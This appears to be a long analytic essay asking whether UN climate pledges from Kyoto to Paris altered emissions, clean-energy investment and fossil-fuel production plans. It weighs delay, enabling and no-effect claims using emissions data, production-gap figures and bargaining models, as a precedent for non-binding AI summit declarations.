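# Climate summit pledges and fossil-fuel expansion as a precedent for AI declarations

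## How climate pledges work, and why AI summits are compared with them

The United Nations climate regime is a set of treaties and yearly conferences through which governments have tried since the early 1990s to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which come mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. Its best-known part is the Conference of the Parties (COP), the annual summit of the states that joined the first of those treaties. At the end of each COP, delegates try to agree by consensus on an overarching political text called the cover decision. Emissions have still risen through most of this period, and many of the governments that accepted these texts have kept approving new coal mines and oil and gas fields.

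Since 2023 governments have also held summits on artificial intelligence, and these too end in non-binding joint statements. Some of the governments taking part are racing one another to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Climate is an obvious precedent to examine because there are three decades of declarations and a fairly good record of what governments did afterwards. But informed people read that record in opposite ways, partly because of confusion about what the governments had promised.

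### From a shared aim to binding targets and back

Delegates adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in New York in May 1992. It entered into force on 21 March 1994 and has 198 parties, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate (United Nations, 1992), but it sets no number for that level. The treaty required all parties to count their emissions and publish national programmes for limiting them. It also required the industrialised countries listed in an annex to adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on the results, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels.

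An aim is weaker than a target. According to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, the Convention "encouraged" rich countries to stabilise emissions, whereas the Protocol commits them. The 1992 text required a review of the rich countries' commitments at the first COP, held in Berlin in 1995. Governments there rejected their existing efforts as inadequate, according to Perlo (2025), *After Paris*, and two years later in Kyoto they agreed on binding targets. These covered 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, and averaged a 5% cut against 1990 over the years 2008 to 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*.

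The Kyoto Protocol is the closest the climate regime has come to the binding limits that critics of voluntary pledges ask for. It set no targets for developing countries, including China. American politicians objected that the United States would limit its own economy while a competitor grew on coal, and in 1997 the US Senate resolved unanimously against any treaty with such an exemption. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the targets covered neither the world's largest emitter at the time nor China, which would soon overtake it.

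At Copenhagen in 2009, heads of government tried to agree on what should come next, but they did not negotiate who would cut emissions by how much. UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) has two blank tables, one for rich countries' 2020 emissions targets and one for developing countries' actions, and each government was to fill in its own row by 31 January 2010. The leaders did name a shared temperature limit of 2°C, and the rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020. The Accord failed to win consensus because some developing countries objected to the closed process that had produced it, so the COP only "takes note" of it, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records. Under pledge and review, as political scientists call this type of arrangement, each state sets its own target, and the others may examine it but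 cannot enforce it.

Two years later, at Durban, governments agreed to negotiate a new instrument that would have legal force and apply to every party. It also had to be one the United States could join. The Paris Agreement of 2015 met these demands by making the treaty binding but letting each country decide the size of its own cut. Because countries set their own cuts, a US president could join without asking the Senate to ratify, which The New Republic (2023) describes as a purpose of the design. Many governments had submitted their intended pledges before the summit opened, as the adopting decision (UNFCCC, 2015) acknowledges, so delegates in Paris negotiated much more over the rules surrounding the pledges than over the size of the cuts.

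### One turn of the Paris cycle

Press accounts often call the Paris Agreement non-binding, while its defenders often call it a legally binding treaty. Each description is true of part of the agreement. Suppose a state announces in 2020 that it will cut its emissions by 40% by 2030.

That announcement is its nationally determined contribution, or NDC. Under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, every party "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain such a pledge, and the secretariat records it in a public registry. The state is therefore legally required to have a pledge, but it chose the figure of 40% itself. The drafters also wrote that each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. They used "shall" for clear legal duties, and lawyers have argued ever since about how binding "will" is.

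The state must also pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving its pledge, but it has no duty to reach 40%. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. According to the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's highest court, a state breaks an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them and still falls short. The state would therefore break the treaty if it did nothing, but not if it did everything it could and reached only 31%.

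Article 13 then requires the government to submit a national inventory of emissions and the information others need to track progress on its pledge, which it does in a biennial transparency report. The duty is binding, but compliance has been patchy. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 first reports by 27 February 2025 and 90 still missing, all from countries not on the industrialised list. Some of these countries surely lacked the capacity to report, and the treaty allows flexibility for developing countries that need it. Second reports are due by December 2026, according to PATPA's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports*.

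A team of outside experts then reviews the report, checking the inventory, the progress towards the pledge and the support the country has given or received. In the first half of 2025 the secretariat completed 29 of these reviews with 225 experts, mostly by visiting the country, according to UNFCCC's *Technical Reviews Advance Climate Transparency and Reporting Capacity* (2025). Once the experts publish their review, other governments consider the country's record in a session called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. By the autumn of 2025 the experts had published 11 review reports, according to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025). C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* (2024) notes that the least developed countries and small island states may go through both stages as groups.

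States must take part in the review, but they face no penalty for a poor result. Article 13 describes the process as non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of sovereignty. Reviewers consider whether a country is carrying out its pledge and whether its data are consistent with the rules, but their listed tasks do not include judging whether the pledge was ambitious enough. Article 15 provides for a separate compliance committee, whose mandate is also non-adversarial and non-punitive.

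Governments assess whether their combined pledges are enough through the global stocktake, which they first held in 2023 and are to repeat every five years. It covers only collective progress, so no country receives a grade. According to the 2023 analysis, limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting emissions to 43% below 2019 levels by 2030. Countries' transparency reports are supposed to feed into the stocktake, but the first of them arrived only after the 2023 stocktake was over.

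Every five years, each party must submit a new NDC "informed by" the stocktake, and the others expect it to be stronger than the last, a process known as the ratchet. Submission is compulsory, but until recently the increase in ambition depended on expectation and embarrassment. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that left governments less discretion than many had claimed. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the judges held that preparing a pledge is not enough and that its content matters. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), they also held that the pledges taken together must be capable of holding warming to 1.5°C. Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) add in *ICJ* that a competent court could order a government to replace an inadequate pledge. The opinion does not itself bind states, and a government can always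 leave the treaty, as Donald Trump ordered the United States to do for a second time in 2025.

### The AI summits

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (10–11 February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Geneva is due to host the next summit in June 2027.

Commentators compare AI summits to COPs because they recur, change hosts and produce joint statements without enforcement. Perlo, writing just after the Paris AI summit, also saw a repeat of the politics that made the Kyoto Protocol fail, with the United States and China each fearing that restraint would give the other an advantage. He took the climate record as a warning that governments should start on enforceable agreements early. He acknowledged that a few countries control the computing power behind advanced AI, whereas emissions have no comparable point of control.

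### Three claims about what the pledges did

His warning assumes that the climate pledges failed, and perhaps that they got in the way of something better. The second idea, the delay claim, is that voluntary pledges postponed binding limits by giving the appearance of action. Bracking (2025), a professor of climate and society at King's College London, makes a version of this claim in *Escaping the COP climate governance trap*. She wrote it just after COP30 in Belém, Brazil, where more than 80 countries had called for an explicit commitment to phase out fossil fuels. The final texts had none, and the Brazilian presidency instead announced voluntary "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process. She calls the COP system "a ritual of delay" and compares it to a pitcher plant, which lures insects with nectar and traps them. In her account, the experts who attend have good intentions and put in years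 of work, but lose the ability to see alternatives such as taxes on aviation or climate tariffs at the border.

Bracking, then, thinks pledges do harm mainly by absorbing attention. If she is right, governments that make pledges should become slower to pass binding measures, or should drop measures already under discussion. Citizens who hear about a pledge should push less for laws, and ministers should cite pledges when challenged about new drilling. At least one official has clearly done this. When the Financial Times asked John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, how record American oil and gas production fitted with US climate diplomacy, he pointed to a phase-out that the US had signed up to at the G7. The New Republic observed that the US had no policies in place to deliver it. The example shows a politician using a pledge as cover, but it doesn't show that Washington would have restricted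 drilling without the pledge, as the claim that pledges delay binding measures also requires. Kyoto is a further difficulty for that claim, because governments tried a binding limit first in that case.

One argument for voluntary pledges is that they prepared the way for the laws, court rulings and investment that later constrained emissions. Jacobs (2025), a political economist at the University of Sheffield, makes this case in *The UN climate summits are working*. He concedes that emissions are still rising but says the right comparison is with a world that had no UN regime. In 2009 scientists were warning of up to 6°C of warming; before Paris the business-as-usual forecast was around 4°C; it is now around 2.5°C. He argues that when governments set targets and subsidies, companies improve solar panels and electric cars, costs fall, and governments can then afford tighter targets. In his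 view, the Paris cycle gets many countries to move in the same direction at once, which makes the market large enough to be worth investing in. He also sees the pledges, especially China's, as minimums, and so expects some countries to exceed them.

Jacobs's temperature figures are only suggestive. "Up to 6°C" is the top of a range while the later figures are central estimates, so comparing them exaggerates the fall. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the treaty's effect from everything else that changed after 2009. He also describes the Paris ratchet as obliging countries to produce ever-stronger targets, which the agreement's word "will" does not clearly support. Better evidence for his view would be climate laws and clean-energy investment that cluster around the pledge deadlines, judges who rely on the pledges, and countries with stronger commitments cutting emissions more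 than otherwise similar countries without them.

Jacobs is partly answering people who credit technology and give the conferences no credit. They claim that emissions followed technology and national interest, whatever governments declared. The Conversation's *Why climate summits fail* (2025) comes close to this no-effect claim. It cites emissions numbers to argue that "not very much" has followed years of words since the first COP in 1995. Strictly, this is a judgement on the summits as governments have run them, since the essay goes on to call for redesign. If the full no-effect claim is right, emissions should not have changed course after Kyoto, Copenhagen or Paris in ways that prices and economic growth cannot explain. Governments should have pledged roughly what they already expected to happen, and countries with binding targets should have followed much the same path as comparable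 countries without them.

Rising emissions, the fact that critics of the summits cite most often, do little to settle the matter because they are compatible with all three claims. The Conversation's *After a disappointing COP29, here’s how to design global climate talks* says that the Paris Agreement has helped avert the worst emissions scenarios but has not led to a single year of falling emissions. Emissions did fall in 2020, because of the pandemic. The claims differ on the counterfactual, meaning what governments would have done without the declarations, which nobody can observe directly. Different claims may also hold in different places or decades. For example, a pledge could delay a carbon tax for ten years and then give a court grounds to order deeper cuts. The evidence includes the emissions record, bargaining theory, experiments, statistical studies, summit texts and court rulings.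 The test for each kind is which of the three claims it makes more likely, and by how much.

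## Emissions, investment and fossil-fuel production plans since 1992

Any account of the effects of climate pledges has to fit the evidence on global carbon dioxide emissions, energy investment, governments' plans to extract coal, oil and gas, and the warming analysts now expect. Researchers measure emissions and investment fairly well, but plans and forecasts are less certain. Most disputes are about what caused the changes in these figures.

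### Fossil emissions since the climate convention

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists, estimates every year how much CO2 people release and where it ends up. The table below uses the 2025 edition of its budget, as reproduced in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), and covers CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. The original figures are in tonnes of carbon, converted here at 3.664 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of carbon. Growth rates are compound yearly averages from the same series.

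| Year | What governments adopted | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Climate convention | 22.5 | |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 | 1.6% |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | 31.5 | 2.2% |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35.4 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | (last year in this edition) | 38.6 | 1.0% |

Emissions in 2024 were 71% higher than in 1992. Growth sped up after Kyoto, stayed at roughly the same pace after Copenhagen and halved after Paris, which seems to offer modest support for the enabling claim. But this pattern depends a good deal on the choice of years. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists both 1992 and 2009 as temporary dips, when weak industry or global disruption held fuel use down. Ending a period in a dip makes its growth look slower and the next period's growth look faster. If the break comes at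 2008 instead of 2009, growth averages 2.5% a year from Kyoto to 2008 and 1.4% from 2008 to Paris, which would put much of the slowdown before the Paris Agreement.

Emissions were almost flat from 2013 to 2016, at about 35.4 billion tonnes a year, partly because coal emissions fell after 2014. They then rose to 37.1 billion tonnes by 2019, in the first three full years after the Paris Agreement entered into force. Anyone who credits the Agreement with the slowdown has to explain why emissions were flattest before it took effect, though many governments had announced their pledges before the summit and energy systems take years to respond.

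The global total is also a poor test of Kyoto, because the Protocol set no targets for the countries where most of the growth took place. Between 2002 and 2012, coal accounted for about 60% of the increase in fossil emissions, and China burned most of the extra coal. Emissions in the countries with targets could have fallen a long way without reversing the global trend. (Whether the targets did cut them is a matter for the statistical studies.)

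Analysts often split emissions into four factors with a formula called the Kaya identity, which SRM360's *Four charts about global CO2 emissions* applies to the years around Paris:

CO2 = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

The formula is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except CO2, but it is useful for showing which factor changed. In the Global Carbon Project's series, emissions per person rose by only 16% between 1992 and 2024, which implies that population grew by about 48%. Emissions per person peaked at just under 4.9 tonnes in 2012 and were 4.7 tonnes in 2024. Much of the population growth took place in countries that emit very little per head, so these figures don't show that it caused most of the rise in emissions. A pledge could in principle affect the last two factors without a visible effect on the total.

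The newest edition of the budget came out in November 2026. Unlike the table, it subtracts the CO2 that cement slowly reabsorbs, so its figure for a given year is slightly lower. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) puts fossil emissions at a record 38.4 billion tonnes in 2025. The budget's researchers expect 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, a fall of 0.4%. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not fall at all.

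If the fall happens, it will be the first since the pandemic. Most of it comes from a 1.9% drop in oil emissions after the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are still rising slightly. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reported that Corinne Le Quéré, one of the scientists involved, said a rebound was likely once the oil tensions eased. National figures vary for similar reasons. US emissions rose in 2025, when cold weather and expensive gas pushed power companies back to coal, and Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a 1.3% fall as that increase reverses. Oil supply, gas prices and weather are enough to explain the global and US changes without climate pledges.

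The slowdown in emissions looks larger if deforestation and other changes in land use are included. Total CO2 then grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, while fossil emissions alone grew by 0.9% a year. Much of the larger slowdown therefore comes from land-use emissions, which averaged about a fifth less than in the previous decade and are harder to estimate than those from burning fuel. It may also not last. The researchers expect peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia, in a strong El Niño year, to lift total CO2 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 even though fossil emissions dip.

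### Investment and the cost of clean energy

Investment has shifted much more clearly than emissions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mainly rich energy-importing countries, publishes the standard yearly estimate of energy investment. *World Energy Investment 2026* estimates that the world will invest $3.4 trillion in energy in 2026, including $2.2 trillion in clean energy. The remaining $1.2 trillion will go to fossil fuels (S&P Global, 2026). The previous edition estimated that $2.2 trillion would go to clean energy and $1.1 trillion to fossil fuels in 2025. The IEA estimates that the two were about equal in 2018.

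The clean total includes nuclear power, energy efficiency and electricity grids, and a new power line counts in full even if much of its electricity comes from coal. The IEA's *Tracking energy investment* also lists items the totals exclude, including operating costs, research and company takeovers. An oil company that spends heavily to keep old fields running may therefore register little investment.

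Clean energy receives two dollars of investment for every dollar that goes to fossil fuels, but investment adds new equipment, while emissions come from all the equipment in use, most of which is old. A new solar farm cuts emissions only if some coal or gas plant then runs less. While energy demand is growing, much of the new clean supply goes to meeting that growth. Carbon Brief cites research by the Global Carbon Project team which found that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. Because the remaining third is not offset, record clean investment and record emissions can happen in the same year.

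The reasons for the shift in investment are less clear. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, described the response to the 2026 oil shock in terms of security. In the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, he expects importing countries to turn to domestic sources, which means renewables and nuclear power in many places and coal, oil or gas in others. That motive is national interest, which fits the no-effect claim. But climate policy and energy security favor many of the same purchases, so the investment totals cannot show which of them drove the spending.

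Renewable energy also became cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated in *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* that between 2010 and 2024 the average cost of electricity fell by about 90% for new large solar plants and about 70% for onshore wind, while the cost of installing battery storage fell by 93%. According to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, said in October 2026 that solar deployment had grown seven times faster than forecasters expected a decade earlier, and that renewables were the cheapest source of new electricity in most of the world. Stiell has an interest in the success of the process he runs, but the cost figures come from the agency.

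Jacobs credits the summits with much of this fall in costs. It is well established that solar manufacturers learned to cut costs by selling into markets that governments had subsidised, but the link from the summits to the subsidies is weaker. Germany began its large solar subsidies in 2000, long before Paris, and solar panels had already been getting cheaper for decades. They went on getting cheaper after the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a treaty. Supporters of the enabling claim can reasonably argue that Germany was acting in the spirit of Kyoto, but the fall in costs is also consistent with the sceptical view that it was building an industry.

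### How much fossil fuel governments plan to extract

The Paris Agreement does not mention coal, oil or gas. Emissions figures count fuel where it is burned, so they do not show how much fuel producing countries plan to extract. Since 2019 a group of research organisations, led in recent editions by the Stockholm Environment Institute, Climate Analytics and the International Institute for Sustainable Development, has tried to provide this information in the *Production Gap Report*.

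The researchers collect the latest official plans and projections for coal, oil and gas output from 20 large producing countries and scale them up to a world total. They convert each fuel into the CO2 that burning it would release, so that a tonne of coal and a barrel of oil can go into the same sum. For comparison they use modelled scenarios in which the world holds warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, and take the middle one of each group. The production gap is the difference between planned output and the output in the scenario, and the report usually expresses it as a percentage:

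gap = (planned output − scenario output) ÷ scenario output

In the 2025 edition, planned output in 2030 is 120% above the 1.5°C path and 77% above the 2°C path. The first figure means that governments' plans add up to 2.2 times what the 1.5°C path allows, not that governments intend to more than double extraction. Because that path falls steeply, a government could keep output flat and still see its gap grow every year. Planned coal output is 500% above the 1.5°C path, gas 92% and oil 31%. The gap is largest for coal because the 1.5°C path cuts it fastest, to about a sixth of what governments plan for 2030.

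The 2023 edition had gaps of 110% and 69%. Between the two editions, planned output went from 2.1 to 2.2 times the 1.5°C path and from 1.69 to 1.77 times the 2°C path. Both ratios rose by about 5%, which is consistent with larger plans and unchanged scenarios, though the rounded percentages allow only a rough check. The 2025 edition also found directly that governments were planning more coal up to 2035, and more gas up to 2050, than they had been two years earlier. Of the 20 countries, 17 planned to raise output of at least one fuel by 2030.

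In December 2023, between the two editions, governments at COP28 in Dubai called for a transition away from fossil fuels for the first time. If such texts worked quickly, planned output should have fallen, or at least stopped rising. Its continued rise is some of the clearest evidence against a strong enabling claim. It is weaker evidence for the delay claim, since nobody knows whether producers would have planned less without the Dubai text.

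Countries may also produce less than they plan. Each producing country tends to assume that it will be the one still selling when demand declines, and they cannot all be right. Energy ministries also have reasons to publish optimistic figures, such as attracting investors. Investment data support the gas plans more than the oil plans. S&P Global's summary of the IEA report shows oil investment falling for a third year in 2026, while spending on new gas supply rises by 8%. The production gap is best read as a measure of what governments want to sell. It is more useful for judging how seriously producers took the summit texts than for predicting emissions in 2030.

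### Projected warming, then and now

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a similar calculation for emissions. Each year it estimates what the world will emit in a given future year if governments carry out their pledges, then subtracts the level that fits a temperature goal to get the emissions gap. In the 2026 edition, the gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against a 1.5°C scenario and 6 billion against a below-2°C scenario, according to *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a UNEP summary reprinted on the environmental blog Desdemona Despair. These figures cover all greenhouse gases, expressed as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

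The 1.5°C gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the scenario that UNEP used a year earlier. That scenario assumed that steep cuts began in 2020, and they did not. UNEP has now concluded that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C, so its new scenario lets warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and come back down by 2100. The gap is 9 billion tonnes smaller because the new scenario allows more warming. Getting back to 1.5°C would mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, which UNEP doubts is achievable.

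Emissions would have to fall from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, but current pledges add up to cuts of 5–8% and 11–15%. UNEP puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 2024, though Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) notes that the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked or only paused. Argus Media reports that the EU's emissions database shows a 0.7% rise in 2025, excluding land use.

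UNEP's warming forecasts for 2100 depend on how much governments do, and it is easy to mix them up. Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) lists them separately:

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Keep current policies and add nothing | 2.8°C |
| Meet their unconditional pledges | 2.7°C |
| Also meet pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign finance | 2.6°C |
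| Also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

Jacobs compares warming of around 4°C forecast before Paris with around 2.5°C now, but the first figure is a business-as-usual forecast and the second is close to a forecast based on pledges. Forecasts based on existing policies fell from about 4°C to 2.8°C, and those based on pledges fell from the 3–3.5°C that UNEP expected in 2015 to 2.6 or 2.7°C. These improvements are smaller than the one Jacobs gives, but still large.

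The first three rows are close together, and a difference of 0.1 or 0.2°C between policies and pledges is roughly what we would expect if the no-effect claim were true. But the gap is narrow partly because of an accounting change. After the United States left the Paris Agreement, UNEP removed the American pledge from its count and used the country's current policies instead. Mail & Guardian reports that this explains most of the apparent narrowing, and that governments elsewhere had made little progress in bringing policies into line with pledges. The new pledges that other countries submitted over the past year barely changed the forecast.

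The American reversal also gives a rough idea of how much one government's policies affect emissions and warming. According to Último Segundo, UNEP estimates that the changes under Donald Trump added 1.5 billion tonnes to expected emissions in 2035 and 0.1–0.2°C to projected warming. This is strong evidence that national policy matters, but much weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because Trump dropped both together and would presumably have dropped the policies anyway.

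Projected warming may also have fallen since 2015 because the old forecasts were too high. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers were wrong to treat the most extreme of the standard scenarios as business as usual, since it assumed an enormous expansion of coal that was never likely. If the baseline was too high, some of the improvement is only the correction of a mistake. UNEP finds that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, and that solar and wind have exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts. These findings are equally consistent with policy having changed the trend and with forecasters having misjudged the technology.

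Climate modellers have recently drawn up new scenarios for their next round of simulations, and Ryan Katz-Rosene points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) that actual CO2 emissions are already above all the main baselines, including the one labelled "High". This may partly reflect data revisions, since the newest carbon budget raised past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year. Emissions above the baselines for a year or two are also little guide to emissions in 2100. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that forecasters always overestimate emissions.

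Going further requires modelling what would have happened otherwise. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025, equal to more than a quarter of that year's fossil emissions. That estimate depends on assumptions about what would have generated the electricity instead, and it does not explain why the clean technology was built. According to the Global Carbon Budget team, China accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide by renewables and electric vehicles. The Chinese pledges that Jacobs reads as minimums might have influenced policy, or they might have been cautious forecasts of what the government would have done anyway.

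## What bargaining theory says about self-set pledges

A government that sets its own climate target can pledge what it expects to do anyway, and the emissions record cannot show how often that happened. Economists model what each country gains and loses by cutting emissions, then work out what a self-interested government would promise under different rules. Their results depend heavily on the assumptions, so no model can prove that the Paris Agreement worked or failed. But a few of these models help clarify what has to be true for each of the three claims to hold.

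### Free riding among ten countries

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Ten identical countries each choose how much to cut their emissions. A cut of size q costs the country that makes it q²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 1 to each of the ten countries, because greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere wherever they are emitted.

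A country acting alone cuts until the next unit costs as much as the country gains from it. The next unit costs q and brings the country 1, so it stops at q = 1, and the ten countries together cut 10. That is far too little, since each unit also brings 1 to each of the other nine. If every country counted those gains as its own, each would cut 10, for a total of 100. Each country's payoff (the benefit of everyone's cuts minus the cost of its own) would be 100 − 50 = 50, compared with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 if each acts alone.

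However, each country would do better still by leaving the other nine to make deep cuts without it, which economists call free riding. If one pulls out and goes back to cutting 1, the remaining nine count only one another's gains, so they cut 9 each. The country that left gains 82 from the total cuts and pays 0.5 for its own, leaving a payoff of 81.5.

Now suppose only k of the ten countries sign a binding treaty, under which each counts the other members' gains as its own. Each member cuts k and each outsider cuts 1, so the total is k² + (10 − k). If instead all ten countries set their own pledges, and each gives the other nine countries' payoffs a weight of 0.2, a further unit of cuts is worth 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 to each country. Each therefore cuts 2.8, and the total is 28.

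| Arrangement | Cut by each member | World total | Member's payoff | Payoff if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 10 | 9.5 | |
| Binding treaty, 3 members | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Binding treaty, 4 members | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Binding treaty, 5 members | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Pledges by all ten, weight 0.2 | 2.8 | 28 | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Binding treaty, all ten | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

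The ten shallow pledges achieve more in total than a binding treaty with four members, but less than one with five. A treaty of five would not last, however, because a member gets 17.5 by staying and 21.5 by leaving. A treaty of four has the same problem. In a treaty of three, no member gains by leaving. That makes it the largest binding treaty that holds together, and it cuts only 16.

Much of the argument about Paris is an argument over which row to compare it with. Against a treaty that binds everyone, the pledges look like a poor substitute, and anyone who thinks such a treaty was within reach will be drawn to the delay claim. Against the treaty that countries would actually have stayed in, they look rather good. (The limit of three matters less if three members account for most of the problem, which may be true of frontier AI.)

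The result depends just as much on the weight of 0.2. At a weight of 0.05, the ten pledges would add up to 14.5, less than the three-member treaty's total. At zero, each country would pledge 1, which is what it would have done without a summit, and the claim of no effect would be right.

### Why a government might pledge more than it has to

The economist Bård Harstad, in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), tries to explain where such a weight could come from. The countries in his model differ only in their energy needs and the amount of renewable capacity they start with. Each country first decides whether to take part in a treaty, and those that stay out do whatever suits them. In every period, each country then decides how much to cut emissions and how much to invest in renewables. A treaty can fix the cuts but not the investment.

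He treats Kyoto as conventional bargaining, in which each country's cut is conditional on everyone else's. The United States accepted a 7% cut, more than it had wanted, as part of mutual concessions. When identical countries bargain this way, each ends up giving the others' payoffs as much weight as its own (a weight of 1).

Under pledge and review, countries announce their own cuts at the same time, then all must accept the whole package. If any country refuses, they all lose time before they can try again. Nobody knows exactly how patient the others are, so each country pledges somewhat more than it would like, to reduce the risk of refusal. But its extra effort doesn't lead anyone else to cut more, so its pledge still gives other countries' interests much less weight than its own. Under conditions Harstad considers reasonable, that weight is below a half. Harstad (2023) finds in a companion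 paper, *Pledge-and-review bargaining*, that the weight rises as countries become less certain of one another's patience.

This may not describe Paris well. Governments adopted the agreement by consensus, but it is hard to think of one that threatened to block it because another country's pledge was too small. If refusal was never a real threat, the weight could have been close to zero.

Harstad's main result is about who takes part. Let n countries participate and give one another's payoffs a weight of w. In the ten-country example, each participant then cuts w(n − 1) more than it would alone, which leaves it better off than with no agreement by (n − 1)² × w × (1 − w/2). If it walks out, the others carry on with slightly smaller cuts, and it gains (n − 1)(n − 2) × w at no cost to itself. Staying pays as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

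n ≤ 1 + 2/w

With full weight, at most three countries stay, however many there are in the world. With a weight of 0.2, the limit is eleven, so all ten countries in the example stay. A lower weight reduces both the benefit and the cost of membership, but the cost falls faster because it rises with the square of the emissions cut.

The formula also implies that as w falls, n rises in proportion, so each member's extra cut stays the same. In the example, each pledging country cuts 2.8 and each member of the three-country treaty cuts 3. The pledges are shallow only compared with a treaty that no country would stay in. This is the best theoretical case for Paris, and it gives some support to the enabling claim, at least in the modest sense that pledges achieved more than any available treaty.

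The case for self-set pledges is weaker when some countries will take part whatever the rules are. Members of the European Union, for instance, cannot easily opt out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined. Harstad estimates the Paris weight at about 1/97, working backwards from its 195 participants, and assumes that Kyoto's was 1. With these weights, the committed countries prefer pledges only if they number 28 or fewer. Kyoto had 37 countries with targets. The European Union had 28 members before Brexit, a match that Harstad calls a coincidence.

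His formulas also show how much the world would give up at that point. Twenty-eight committed countries under Kyoto rules would cut 756 units beyond what they would do anyway, while 195 countries under Paris rules would cut 390. The 28 would still prefer Paris, because each would bear a much smaller cost. Harstad notes that committed countries want to switch to pledges sooner than is good for the world as a whole, which fits the delay claim better. In this version, governments knowingly choose the weaker regime because it suits them.

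Another problem is that Harstad infers the weight from the number of countries that joined, so he can't also count that number as evidence for the model. Inferring Kyoto's weight the same way, from its 37 members, gives 1/18 instead of 1, which makes the supposedly deep treaty hardly deeper than Paris.

Small promises are also easier to keep. Harstad's handbook chapter *On International Cooperation* (2024) gives a simple version of the condition: countries comply if the weight w is no more than twice δ, which measures how much they value the next period relative to this one. A treaty with full weight holds only if δ is at least 0.5, while pledges with a weight of 0.2 hold at 0.1. Harstad uses this to explain why Kyoto's targets had to be legally binding and the Paris pledges did not. But the condition assumes that a single breach ends cooperation for good, and other governments kept submitting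 pledges after Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

### A model in which Kyoto does better

Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, keep Harstad's account of the bargaining but change the cost of investing in clean energy. Harstad has that cost depend only on how much a country invests now, while they have it also depend on how much clean capacity the country already has. They then look only at cases that match the real membership, with 37 countries staying in a Kyoto-style treaty and 195 in a Paris-style one.

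A deep treaty can keep 37 countries, despite the limit of three, because its members can change how long it lasts. If one country refuses to join, the others sign for a single period, hoping it will join next time. Countries invest less in clean energy under a short treaty, so emissions are higher for that period, which harms the country that refused along with everyone else. This makes refusing less attractive, so more countries stay in.

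Eichner and Schopf sort the possible economies into three types, according to which condition limits membership under each treaty. In two of the types, Kyoto's members are better off than they would be under Paris. In the third, they are better off under Kyoto only if the Paris weight is below 0.0174. Harstad's estimate of 1/97, or about 0.0103, is below that threshold. In one of Eichner and Schopf's examples, the weight is exactly at the threshold, so members do equally well under either treaty. In that example, each Paris member makes about 4.4 times the effort it would make alone, compared with 37 times for each Kyoto member, and the world emits less under Kyoto.

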